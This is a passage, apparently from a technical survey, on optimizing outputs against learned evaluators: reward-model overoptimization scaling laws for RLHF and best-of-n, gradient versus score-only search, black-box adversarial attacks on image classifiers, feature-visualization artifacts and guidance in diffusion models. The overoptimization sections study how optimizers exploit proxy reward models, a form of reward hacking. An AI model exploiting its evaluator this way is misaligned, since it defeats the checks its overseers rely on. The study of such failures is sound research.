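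They used two optimizers: best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Neither one differentiates the reward model. With d = √KL, the gold score gains followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and other factors, and they differ between the two optimizers. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. (Replacing z with √2·d gives the quality curve in the worked example the same form, with α ≈ 0.42 and β = 0.05.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

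Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers that no longer resemble the proxy's training data, where features that used to indicate quality stop doing so. Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a high proxy score would favor both true quality and noise, in proportion to their variances, so true quality would still rise. If the variances were equal, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real. Larger proxy models had smaller β, so quality held up better under the same amount of optimization.

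Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, or the same damage. Some of that KL comes from changes that don't affect the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. In the worked example, equal KL gave equal quality because both methods changed only z, so the example is a limited guide to real generators.

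Reinforcement learning also moves a model far from its starting point without using the evaluator's gradient. Each step builds on the last, and the KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while for best-of-n sampling it grows only with the logarithm of n. Repeated search using only scores can therefore over-optimize much as gradient ascent does, though it usually needs many more evaluations. Experiments that fine-tune image generators both with the gradient and with scores alone test how much the difference matters in practice.

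*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the earlier reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. That curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores for their smallest proxy, although a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%. If the theory is right, the optimal KL budget grows only with ln M, so doubling it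 requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of samples that imitates reinforcement learning, but not an optimizer that differentiates the proxy. All of these experiments used text, and none used fresh human ratings as the final measure.

### Jagged evaluators

The evaluator in the worked example is linear, so it has no fine detail to exploit. Real evaluators have more jagged score surfaces, as invisible adversarial changes to photographs demonstrate. On such a surface, following the exact gradient and searching with random probes can produce different images.

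A common way to estimate a slope from scores is to add Gaussian noise to the current image μ many times and score the results. With ε a list of standard Gaussian numbers and σ the size of the probes,

∇E[r(μ + σε)] = E[r(μ + σε)ε] / σ.

The right-hand side uses only scores and doesn't require differentiating the evaluator. It weights each random ε by the score it produced, averages the results, and divides by σ. This works because the average score on the left is an integral of r(y) weighted by the Gaussian density of y around μ. Only the density depends on μ, and its derivative with respect to μ is the density times (y − μ)/σ², where (y − μ)/σ² equals ε/σ.

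However, the method estimates the slope of the *average* score in a cloud around μ, not the slope at μ itself. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as adding a Gaussian blur to the objective. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that the blurred score has a usable slope even where the original score jumps. The blur also removes detail much finer than σ.

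Suppose the evaluator in the worked example also makes an error of 0.00001 · sin(1000xᵢ) on each value xᵢ, unrelated to true quality. In an ordinary image, the 786,432 errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.006. But an optimizer can move every value to the nearest peak of the sine wave, at most 0.003 away. The errors are then all positive and add up to 7.9, although the total movement is only about 0.2% of the image's norm.

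Following the exact gradient leads to those crests. The ripples' slopes have a combined length of about 6.3, compared with 1 for the slope along z, so most of the gradient consists of errors. When a score-only optimizer uses probes with σ = 0.005, the blur multiplies the ripples' slopes by e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004, leaving almost only the slope along z. Best-of-n does not find the crests either. Even if it selected on the ripples alone, best-of-10,000 would gain only about 0.02.

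Exploiting fine errors like these takes a large KL. The σ√(2K) limit also holds for these ripples, so gaining half of the 7.9 points takes at least 200,000 nats, whereas 200 nats could be enough to raise z to 20. A strict KL limit would therefore rule out this kind of exploitation for any optimizer, with or without a gradient. Without such a limit, an optimizer with a gradient can reach an enormous KL using one backward pass per step. Flattening the reward model is another remedy, because it shrinks the ripples.

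The size of the probes determines what a score-only search misses. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared blurred search with finite differences on simple two-dimensional score surfaces. On a slope interrupted by small false peaks, a search with wide probes (σ = 0.16) passed over all of them and reached the best region. With narrow probes (σ = 0.002), it got stuck on the first peak, as finite differences did. On a ridge that narrowed towards the top, a search with σ = 0.12 could not get far because much of its cloud of probes would have fallen off the sides. Finite differences followed the ridge to the end.

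Blurring the score can also go wrong. Lehman and colleagues tested a peak with a hole in the middle. With σ = 0.16, the search settled in the hole, where the score is lowest, because the points sampled around it had a high average score. An optimizer that blurs the score searches for regions that are good on average, so someone who wants a single picture still has to check the one at the centre.

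### Adversarial examples from scores alone

Blurring does not hide every adversarial pattern, because adversarial examples can be built without a gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did this with fairly few evaluations, or *queries*, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They attacked an ImageNet classifier and could see only its class probabilities. For each of 1,000 photographs, they picked a wrong class at random and tried to change the classifier's prediction to that class without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05.

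The attack used the random-probe estimate above, with 50 queries per step, and then changed each pixel value according to the sign of its estimated slope. It succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs with a median of 11,550 queries, far fewer than the 536,406 that two-sided finite differences would need for a single gradient of a 299-by-299 image.

The attack's 50 queries per step form 25 pairs with opposite noise. By the √(m/d) rule, 25 random directions in 268,203 dimensions recover only about 1% of the slope, yet about 230 such steps were enough to fool the classifier. This suggests that the classifier is so sensitive to small changes that an optimizer can fool it with very poor estimates of the gradient.

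The probes were also tiny: σ was 0.001, a fiftieth of the permitted change. At that size the blur removes only the finest detail, so Ilyas and colleagues followed a slope close to that of the real score. The attack is therefore good evidence that score-only search needs many queries, but weak evidence that blurring protects an evaluator. In the ripple example, too, cutting σ from 0.005 to 0.0005 would leave 88% of the ripples' slopes in the estimate. The optimizer would still have to measure hundreds of thousands of slopes from scores, but the blur would no longer hide the errors.

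Newer attacks need far fewer queries. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran several of them with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. One of these, the Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps each change that helps. It fooled an undefended classifier 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 pictures, and successful attacks took 112 queries on average. On ImageNet, it fooled a vision transformer 97.9% of the time. These attacks could produce any wrong label, which is easier than producing a chosen one, so the query counts are not directly comparable with those of Ilyas and colleagues. Still, an attack that succeeds in an average of 112 queries on images with 3,072 values cannot be incurring anything close to the worst-case penalty. Square patches are apparently much better directions to try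 than independent noise in every pixel.

When an attacker can see only an evaluator's scores, its owner can defend it by altering those scores. Javeri and colleagues' defence slightly changes the probabilities a classifier returns, so that the slopes an attacker infers from them are misleading, but keeps the top label the same. It cut the Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%. But it changes only the returned numbers, so it offers no protection against someone who has the classifier's weights and can run the backward pass on the original scores.

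## Optimizing pixels directly: feature visualization and adversarial patterns

Much of what researchers know about following an exact gradient through pixel space comes from *feature visualization*, a technique for studying neural networks. Researchers pick part of a network and optimize an image until that part responds strongly, hoping to see what it detects. The strength of the response takes the place of the proxy score.

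### Activation maximization

The standard procedure, *activation maximization*, begins with a target, which can be a single neuron, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image) or a *logit* (the class score S_c before the softmax). The optimizer starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the target's value. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) took 2,560 steps per image in *Feature Visualization*. The score surface has many local peaks, so different starting noise can lead to a different image.

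Like Simonyan and colleagues, they got better pictures by optimizing logits than by optimizing probabilities, but they suggest another possible reason, which is that the softmax makes the optimization harder.

Olah and colleagues argue that optimizing an image is better than searching a dataset for photographs that excite the target, because it better separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. A single optimized image can also mislead, though. For one neuron, the image had eyes and fur, like the top of a dog's head. When they optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. The photographs that excited this neuron included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

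### Noise instead of pictures

Without constraints, activation maximization usually fails to produce a recognizable picture. Olah and colleagues got images full of noise and *high-frequency* patterns, whose values alternate over a few pixels, and the network responded strongly to them. Careful tuning of the step size did not help. Long runs also brought out some of what the neuron really detects, but the patterns dominated. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimization still often produces such artifacts, and compares them to adversarial examples. (Evolutionary search can also produce meaningless high-scoring images, without a gradient.)

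Olah and colleagues do not fully understand the cause, but think that strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of it. A convolution computes the same weighted sum at many positions, and with a stride of 2 it skips every other position. For example, if each unit in a layer adds up three neighbouring pixels of a one-dimensional image, and each unit starts two pixels after the last, neighbouring units overlap by one pixel. Every other pixel then feeds two units, and the pixels in between feed only one. If all the units affect the score equally, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1, and gradient ascent adds this pattern to the image at every step. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes on only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient reaches that value and is zero for the rest of the block.

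### Remedies and what they change

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for high frequencies from the score. A common choice, *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 224 pixels, a faint alternation between 0.45 and 0.55 has a total variation of 223 × 0.1 = 22.3, while one sharp edge from 0.2 to 0.8 has only 0.6. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real detail such as fur and grass, which consist of many small edges.

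Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the optimizer maximizes the average score over these transformations. If a checkerboard moves by one pixel, its light and dark squares swap, so a response that depends on exact alignment tends to cancel out in the average. The same shift hardly changes an eye or a wheel many pixels wide. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations worked well. They shifted images by up to 16 pixels, scaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels. *SALVE* (2025) still combines penalties with random transformations, using them to visualize features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the activations of the first.

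A *learned prior* replaces these rules of thumb with a model trained on real images. The optimizer can search only among the outputs of a generator, or it can add the log-probability of the image under the model to the score. If the score is the log-probability of class c, the sum is

log P(c | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log P(c).

The last term does not depend on the image, so maximizing the sum finds the most probable image of class c. Learned priors give the most photorealistic results of the methods that Olah and colleagues compare.

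The *Fourier parameterization* leaves the score and the set of possible images alone. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a coefficient a_f at its frequency f. The optimizer adjusts a rescaled number z_f instead, where a_f = w_f · z_f and w_f is roughly 1/f, because fine waves are weaker than coarse ones in natural photographs. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to z_f is w_f times the slope with respect to a_f. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes a_f by

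η · w_f² · ∂S/∂a_f.

For the same slope, a wave with 100 cycles across the image moves 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle.

Suppose the score is −(L − 1)² − (H − 1)², where L is the coefficient of the one-cycle wave and H is the coefficient of the 100-cycle wave, which is meaningless to people. The maximum is at L = H = 1. Ordinary gradient ascent from zero raises L and H at the same rate. With the Fourier scaling, H is only about 0.0005 when L reaches 0.99, but H also reaches 0.99 if the optimizer runs for 10,000 times as many steps. The parameterization changes the path of the ascent but not the location of the maxima, so the picture is cleaner here only because the optimizer stops early.

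On a surface with many peaks, a different path can also lead to a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not tell which effect mattered more. Their runs kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the ascent had not converged. But when they switched off every other remedy, the scaling seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

### Fixing the magnitudes

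The Fourier parameterization works less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it on a vision transformer and found much more high-frequency energy in the results than in ImageNet photographs. The paper did not find this with VGG, an older network with five pooling layers, so pooling alone cannot explain the high-frequency patterns.

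Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). It sets every magnitude to the average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. They chose to free the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Unlike the Fourier parameterization, MACO excludes most images from the search, and more steps cannot bring them back.

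Fixing the magnitudes is not enough to prevent adversarial patterns, because natural images contain some fine detail and these patterns need very little. MACO therefore also applies random noise and random crops. Removing these two transformations raised the average logit from 5.05 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs of the class. With the Fourier method, removing the transformations raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4 and also made the images less natural.

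Fel and colleagues tested their visualizations on six other ImageNet classifiers. For visualizations of one of the transformers, these classifiers assigned 64% to 96% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 25% to 61% for the Fourier method. They also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly hidden photographs would activate a unit more. People who saw MACO images of the unit did better than those who saw Fourier images, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualizations.

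A later comparison is less favourable to MACO. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used CLIP to classify visualizations of five networks. CLIP identified the correct class for 4% to 18% of MACO's images, compared with 65% to 71% of real photographs. A ResNet50 correctly classified only 29% of the MACO images optimized for it. *VITAL* ran MACO at 224 by 224 pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues used 512 by 512, which may explain part of the gap. The earlier comparison also used six ImageNet classifiers, which share a training set and probably many errors, while CLIP learned from captions.

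VITAL, their own method, records how strongly each channel responds across real images of the class, then optimizes a new image to have a similar distribution of responses instead of maximizing the target. This discourages repeating patterns, which excite a channel in too many places at once to match that distribution. CLIP recognized 56% to 68% of these images, and 58 people also found them easier to interpret. Part of that advantage comes from the real images, which give the optimizer a lot of information about what the class looks like.

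### The evaluator or the search

The patterns might come from errors in the evaluator or from a search that allows every possible image. Experiments that change only the evaluator or only the search help distinguish these explanations.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the patterns to the training data. They call a feature *non-robust* if it helps predict an image's label but a tiny change to the image can make it indicate the wrong one. To test whether such features exist, they altered CIFAR-10 photographs almost invisibly until a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled each image with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these apparently mislabelled images.

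The new classifier correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images, where chance is 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so whatever a person could see in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on this version still reached 43.7%. The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them. On this account, a classifier is right to use these patterns on ordinary photographs, but they mislead it when an optimizer adds them to an image without a cat. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

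Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns are informative in general. They built datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways. With contrastive learning, which teaches a network without labels to match altered copies of the same image, training on the robust CIFAR-10 features gave 79% of the accuracy of training on ordinary images, and the non-robust features gave 43%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that adversarial examples made for networks trained in one way hardly fool networks trained in another. If that holds for preference models, a held-out evaluator is more likely to expose an adversarial pattern if it had a different kind of training from the model the pattern was optimized against.

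An *adversarially trained* classifier learns to ignore such patterns. For each training image, the trainer finds the small change that does most damage to the classification, and then adjusts the weights to classify the changed image correctly:

minimize over θ: E[max L(x + δ, y)], with the maximum over small changes δ.

Here L is the classification error and y is the label. In the earlier ripple example, this training flattens the ripples around natural images, so the remaining gradient points mostly towards larger, visible changes.

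Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, showed that plain gradient ascent on such a classifier produces recognizable animals and objects. They used no frequency penalty, random transformation or generator. The search was not completely free, because it stayed within a fixed distance of its starting point, which they drew from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the class. Still, the same kind of ascent on an ordinary classifier makes changes that people can't see or interpret, so the evaluator clearly matters. The robust classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. Accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether an evaluator's gradient leads to good pictures. (Later work, such as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), used robust classifiers to guide diffusion models.)

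The Inception Score overstated the quality of the pictures. This score is higher when another classifier's predictions are confident and varied, and the pictures reached 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But their FID, which measures the distance between the features of generated and real images (lower is better), was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks and so produce confident predictions in the scoring classifier too.

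Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed the search and left the evaluator alone. They optimized images to match a text prompt according to ordinary CLIP models, which are easy to fool with small pixel changes. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they built the image from components at many resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)),

where Pᵣ is a small image of r by r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and tanh keeps the result within the valid range. The optimizer adjusts all the components at once. At each step it also averages the gradient over 32 copies with random shifts and added noise.

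The 224-by-224 component can represent any image by itself, so the decomposition doesn't rule out any images. Like the Fourier parameterization, it changes the path that optimization takes. The gradient for the single pixel of the 1-by-1 component is the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 positions in the full image. If these gradients agree in sign, the component changes quickly, and if they alternate in sign, they cancel out. Unlike the decomposition, the random shifts and noise change the objective, because a pattern must now keep its score when it is shifted and noise is added.

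Optimizing the pixels directly gave the usual adversarial noise. Adding the random changes and using three CLIP models together produced some structure, and adding the multi-resolution components produced coherent pictures of volcanoes and city streets after only 100 steps. The evidence of quality is mostly examples, without ratings by people. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the method works.

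The search had become much less likely to find invisible patterns, but it could still exploit CLIP by putting the words of the prompt in the picture, which CLIP scores highly. The search therefore used a negative weight on the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep text out.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images to increase the response that a model of brain activity predicted in a region that responds to faces. The optimized greyscale image had a predicted response of 0.339. Allowing colour tripled the number of parameters and raised the response only to 0.343, but covered the face in a pink and teal tint and fine adversarial texture. The evaluator, objective and number of steps were the same, so the size of the search space determined which of these two quite different images the optimizer reached.

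Both optimized images scored about four times as high as a photograph of a real face (0.080), although Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph. Among their repeated runs, the run with the highest response did not clearly produce the most face-like image. This result is relevant to the dispute among alignment researchers over what maximizing a face score produces.

An adversarial pattern therefore appears only when the evaluator rewards it and the search reaches it. Changing either one was enough to get recognizable pictures. Noise from an unconstrained run shows that the evaluator has errors, but other optimizers using the same gradient may not find them.

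### Better pictures, less information

Someone who only wants a good picture can use the strongest image prior available, but a stronger prior also contributes more of the picture, which makes it harder to tell what a network detects. If a search among a generator's outputs produces a face, the face may come from the generator. Bladon and Bent avoided generators for this reason. Ilyas and colleagues argue that priors hide features the network uses, and Fel and colleagues concede that showing a network's reliance on misleading features may require images with unnatural frequencies.

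Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the dilemma mathematically. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s the response of the target. They look for the distribution q that stays closest to p, measured by KL divergence, while its average response reaches a chosen level. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where a larger β gives stronger responses and less natural images. Maximizing s(x) − λR(x), with R a penalty such as total variation, finds the most probable point of a similar distribution in which exp(−λR(x)) takes the place of p(x). A penalty is thus a hidden prior, and a crude one, since total variation treats a flat grey square as the most natural image of all.

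Even with a perfect prior, the most probable image need not be typical. In the earlier example with 786,432 independent Gaussian values, typical images have a norm of about 887, but the most probable image has a norm of zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model guided by the gradient of s to sample from q instead of maximizing it.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision network, after adjusting the methods to give similar responses (16.2 for theirs and 16.5 for MACO). Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Zhou and colleagues' images averaged 2.92 and MACO's averaged 1.92. This is good evidence that high responses don't require strange images. But the ratings only measure whether the images had a clear meaning, and a diffusion model could supply one that the feature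 itself lacks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that affect the network's responses. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) relies even more on a strong prior, using a diffusion model to generate a unit's preferred images without optimizing each one.

### Can a visualization be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that a network's visualizations can be unrelated to how it handles photographs. They added a small circuit to an image classifier, with a detector that distinguishes natural images from the synthetic ones that arise during optimization. The circuit passes on the response of, say, a feather unit when the image is natural and a doughnut unit when it is synthetic, so the visualization shows a doughnut while the network still recognizes feathers. Doing this to the whole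 last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

These manipulations require altering the network, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to unaltered networks. Suppose a unit's response ranges from 0 to 1, and optimization has found the images with the lowest and highest responses. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, knowing the two extreme images can't guarantee a smaller error, because another network can share the same extremes and respond differently to all other images. This is a worst-case result, so a typical trained network may be more predictable.

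Their test on an unaltered network, Inception-V1, is more relevant to ordinary use. If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should excite roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of activations in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for a cat visualization were no more like those for cat photographs than like those for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The optimized images thus reached a high class score largely through different activations from those of natural images.

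Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They ran the test on the 2017 method and one older network, and they urge anyone who proposes a new method to run it too.

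## Steering a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient

In classifier guidance, the classifier's gradient shifts the image towards a chosen class, while a diffusion model keeps it close to natural images. The diffusion model provides the image prior that pixel optimization lacks.

### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

Let xₜ be the noisy image at noise level t and y the chosen class. By Bayes' rule,

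p(xₜ | y) = p(xₜ) · p(y | xₜ) / p(y).

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to xₜ removes p(y), which does not depend on the image:

∇log p(xₜ | y) = ∇log p(xₜ) + ∇log p(y | xₜ).

A diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, because its noise estimate ε̂ is approximately −bₜ∇log p(xₜ). The second term is a classifier's gradient with respect to its input. A generator trained without labels can therefore produce images of a chosen class using a separate classifier.

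That classifier has to work on noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained one on ImageNet photographs with noise added at every level. They also multiplied its gradient by a *guidance scale* s, so the sampler follows

∇log p(xₜ) + s∇log p(y | xₜ).

With a deterministic sampler, this means replacing ε̂ with ε̂ − s·bₜ∇log p(y | xₜ) at each step and leaving everything else unchanged.

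Because s∇log p(y | x) equals ∇log p(y | x)ˢ, the guided sampler targets a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)ˢ. If two corgi pictures are equally likely under p(x) and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the sampler should produce the first 1.8 times as often as the second when s = 1, and 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as often when s = 10. Raising s therefore concentrates the output on pictures that the classifier labels with confidence, and unusual poses or half-hidden dogs become rare.

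This distribution has the same form as the one Zhou and colleagues derived for feature visualization, with log p(y | x) as the response and s in place of β. But it describes the output only approximately. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* cites a proof that scales other than 1 do not, in general, correspond to a valid probability density.

Dhariwal and Nichol's figures for 256-by-256 ImageNet images show the trade-off. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

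| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
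| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Guidance at scale 1 more than halved the FID of the generator trained with labels. Scale 10 lost much of that gain because the images became much less varied. The best of these results beat those of the leading GANs of the time, an older type of generator.

At scale 1, which in theory should give exactly the right result, the generator trained without labels produced pictures that did not show the intended class, even though the classifier gave that class a probability of about 50%. At larger scales the probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures did show the class. The classifier's score was thus a misleading proxy at scale 1 and a more trustworthy one at larger scales, the reverse of the usual pattern in overoptimization. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples,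 citing sample pictures and metrics computed from a classifier's features.

### The adversarial-attack worry

Both FID and the Inception Score rely on a network trained to classify ImageNet. Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a guided sampler takes repeated steps along a classifier's gradient, just as a gradient-based adversarial attack does. Guidance might therefore improve classifier-based metrics by fooling classifiers rather than by making better pictures. Patterns that transfer between classifiers had already inflated the Inception Score of Santurkar and colleagues' images.

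Ho and Salimans responded by removing the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to work both with and without a class label, by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples (10% or 20% worked best). At each sampling step, the network estimates the noise twice, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, y) + w · (ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂(xₜ)).

This works because, by Bayes' rule, p(y | xₜ) is proportional to p(xₜ | y) / p(xₜ), so exact conditional and unconditional noise estimates would differ by a multiple of the gradient of log p(y | xₜ). In practice, the estimates come from an unconstrained network, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier, and following it is not a gradient attack on one.

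*Classifier-free guidance* nevertheless produced the same trade-off. On 128-by-128 ImageNet, raising w from 0 to 0.3 lowered the FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and raised the Inception Score from 82 to 158. At w = 4, the Inception Score reached 421, but the FID rose to 21.5. Guidance can therefore improve both metrics without a classifier's gradient, so the gains can be explained without an attack on the classifier. Classifier guidance may still get part of its gain that way.

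*AdvDiff* (2023) and *NatADiff* (2025) deliberately use guidance to generate images that classifiers mislabel, and *NatADiff* concludes that the mechanism is the same as in ordinary classifier guidance. The classifier's label can therefore be wrong even when the image looks realistic.

### What goes wrong at high scales

Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided samples had saturated colours as well as less variety. A likely reason is that the formula extrapolates beyond the network's two noise estimates. Later papers usually quote the scale as ω = 1 + w, so ω = 1 means no extra guidance. If the estimate for one value is 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the sampler uses 0.3 + 5.5 × 0.2 = 1.4 at ω = 5.5. At ω = 20 it uses 4.3, far from either estimate.

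Preference models tend to give higher scores to images made with a larger guidance scale, ω. *Guidance Matters* (2026) generated "an astronaut riding a horse" with Stable Diffusion XL at ω = 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. HPSv2 scored the images 31.45, 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60, although those at the highest scales were visibly degraded. On a set of Pick-a-Pic prompts, ImageReward and CLIP's text-match score also favoured larger scales over this range, but PickScore and the LAION predictor did not.

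This bias had misled researchers who were developing new guidance methods. *Guidance Matters* measures how far each method moves the noise estimate along the direction of ordinary classifier-free guidance, then compares the method with ordinary guidance at that *effective scale*. One of the eight methods was a decoy designed to raise scores without improving pictures. It randomly blanks words in the prompt to create an extra, weaker estimate. On 3,200 prompts, HPSv2 scored the decoy above ordinary guidance at ω = 5.5 in 67% of comparisons, but in 47% once the scales matched. For the best method, Z-Sampling, the figure fell from 91% to 72%. Averaged over five evaluators, each of the other seven methods won at most 53% of matched comparisons. A method that reduces oversaturation won only 18% of its comparisons under HPSv2 even before matching.

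In these experiments, choosing a method or guidance scale by its HPSv2 score was enough to exploit HPSv2's bias toward strong guidance, even though nobody computed the scorer's gradient. The paper judges the damage to the images from examples rather than human ratings, so it does not establish the scale at which people would start to object. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), scores generally improved up to a guidance weight of about 6 and then fell, while the images became less natural and eventually chaotic.

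### Accurate classifiers with useless gradients

Classifier guidance needs the gradient of log p(y | xₜ), but the ordinary training loss depends only on the classifier's outputs. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* builds on a 2020 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and training loss stay the same.

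A tiny wave can have a steep slope, like the ripples in the earlier example. Suppose we add (5/k) · sin(kx₁) to one class score, where x₁ is a single pixel value and k is a million. The score changes by at most 0.000005, but its slope with respect to that pixel changes by as much as 5. Ordinary training does not penalize such a wave.

Adversarial training does penalize it, so the paper uses an adversarially robust classifier for guidance. Training adds a random level of noise to each photograph, then attacks the noisy image. The attack takes at most seven gradient steps and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. Without early stopping, heavy noise combined with a full attack would overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

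The paper compared three ways of sampling from the same label-trained generator at 128 by 128 pixels:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust classifier worked best at s = 1, the value that Bayes' rule prescribes, and the ordinary one at s = 0.5.

Human raters also compared 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same class and the same random seed. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one's, and the rest expressed no preference. Counted by pair, the robust classifier's image won 61.5% and the ordinary one's 31.5%. These ratings are better evidence than the small difference in FID, since a classifier can't inflate people's answers the way Ho and Salimans feared. But the advantage is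 moderate, and the ordinary classifier had already halved the FID, even though its gradients could in theory have been useless.

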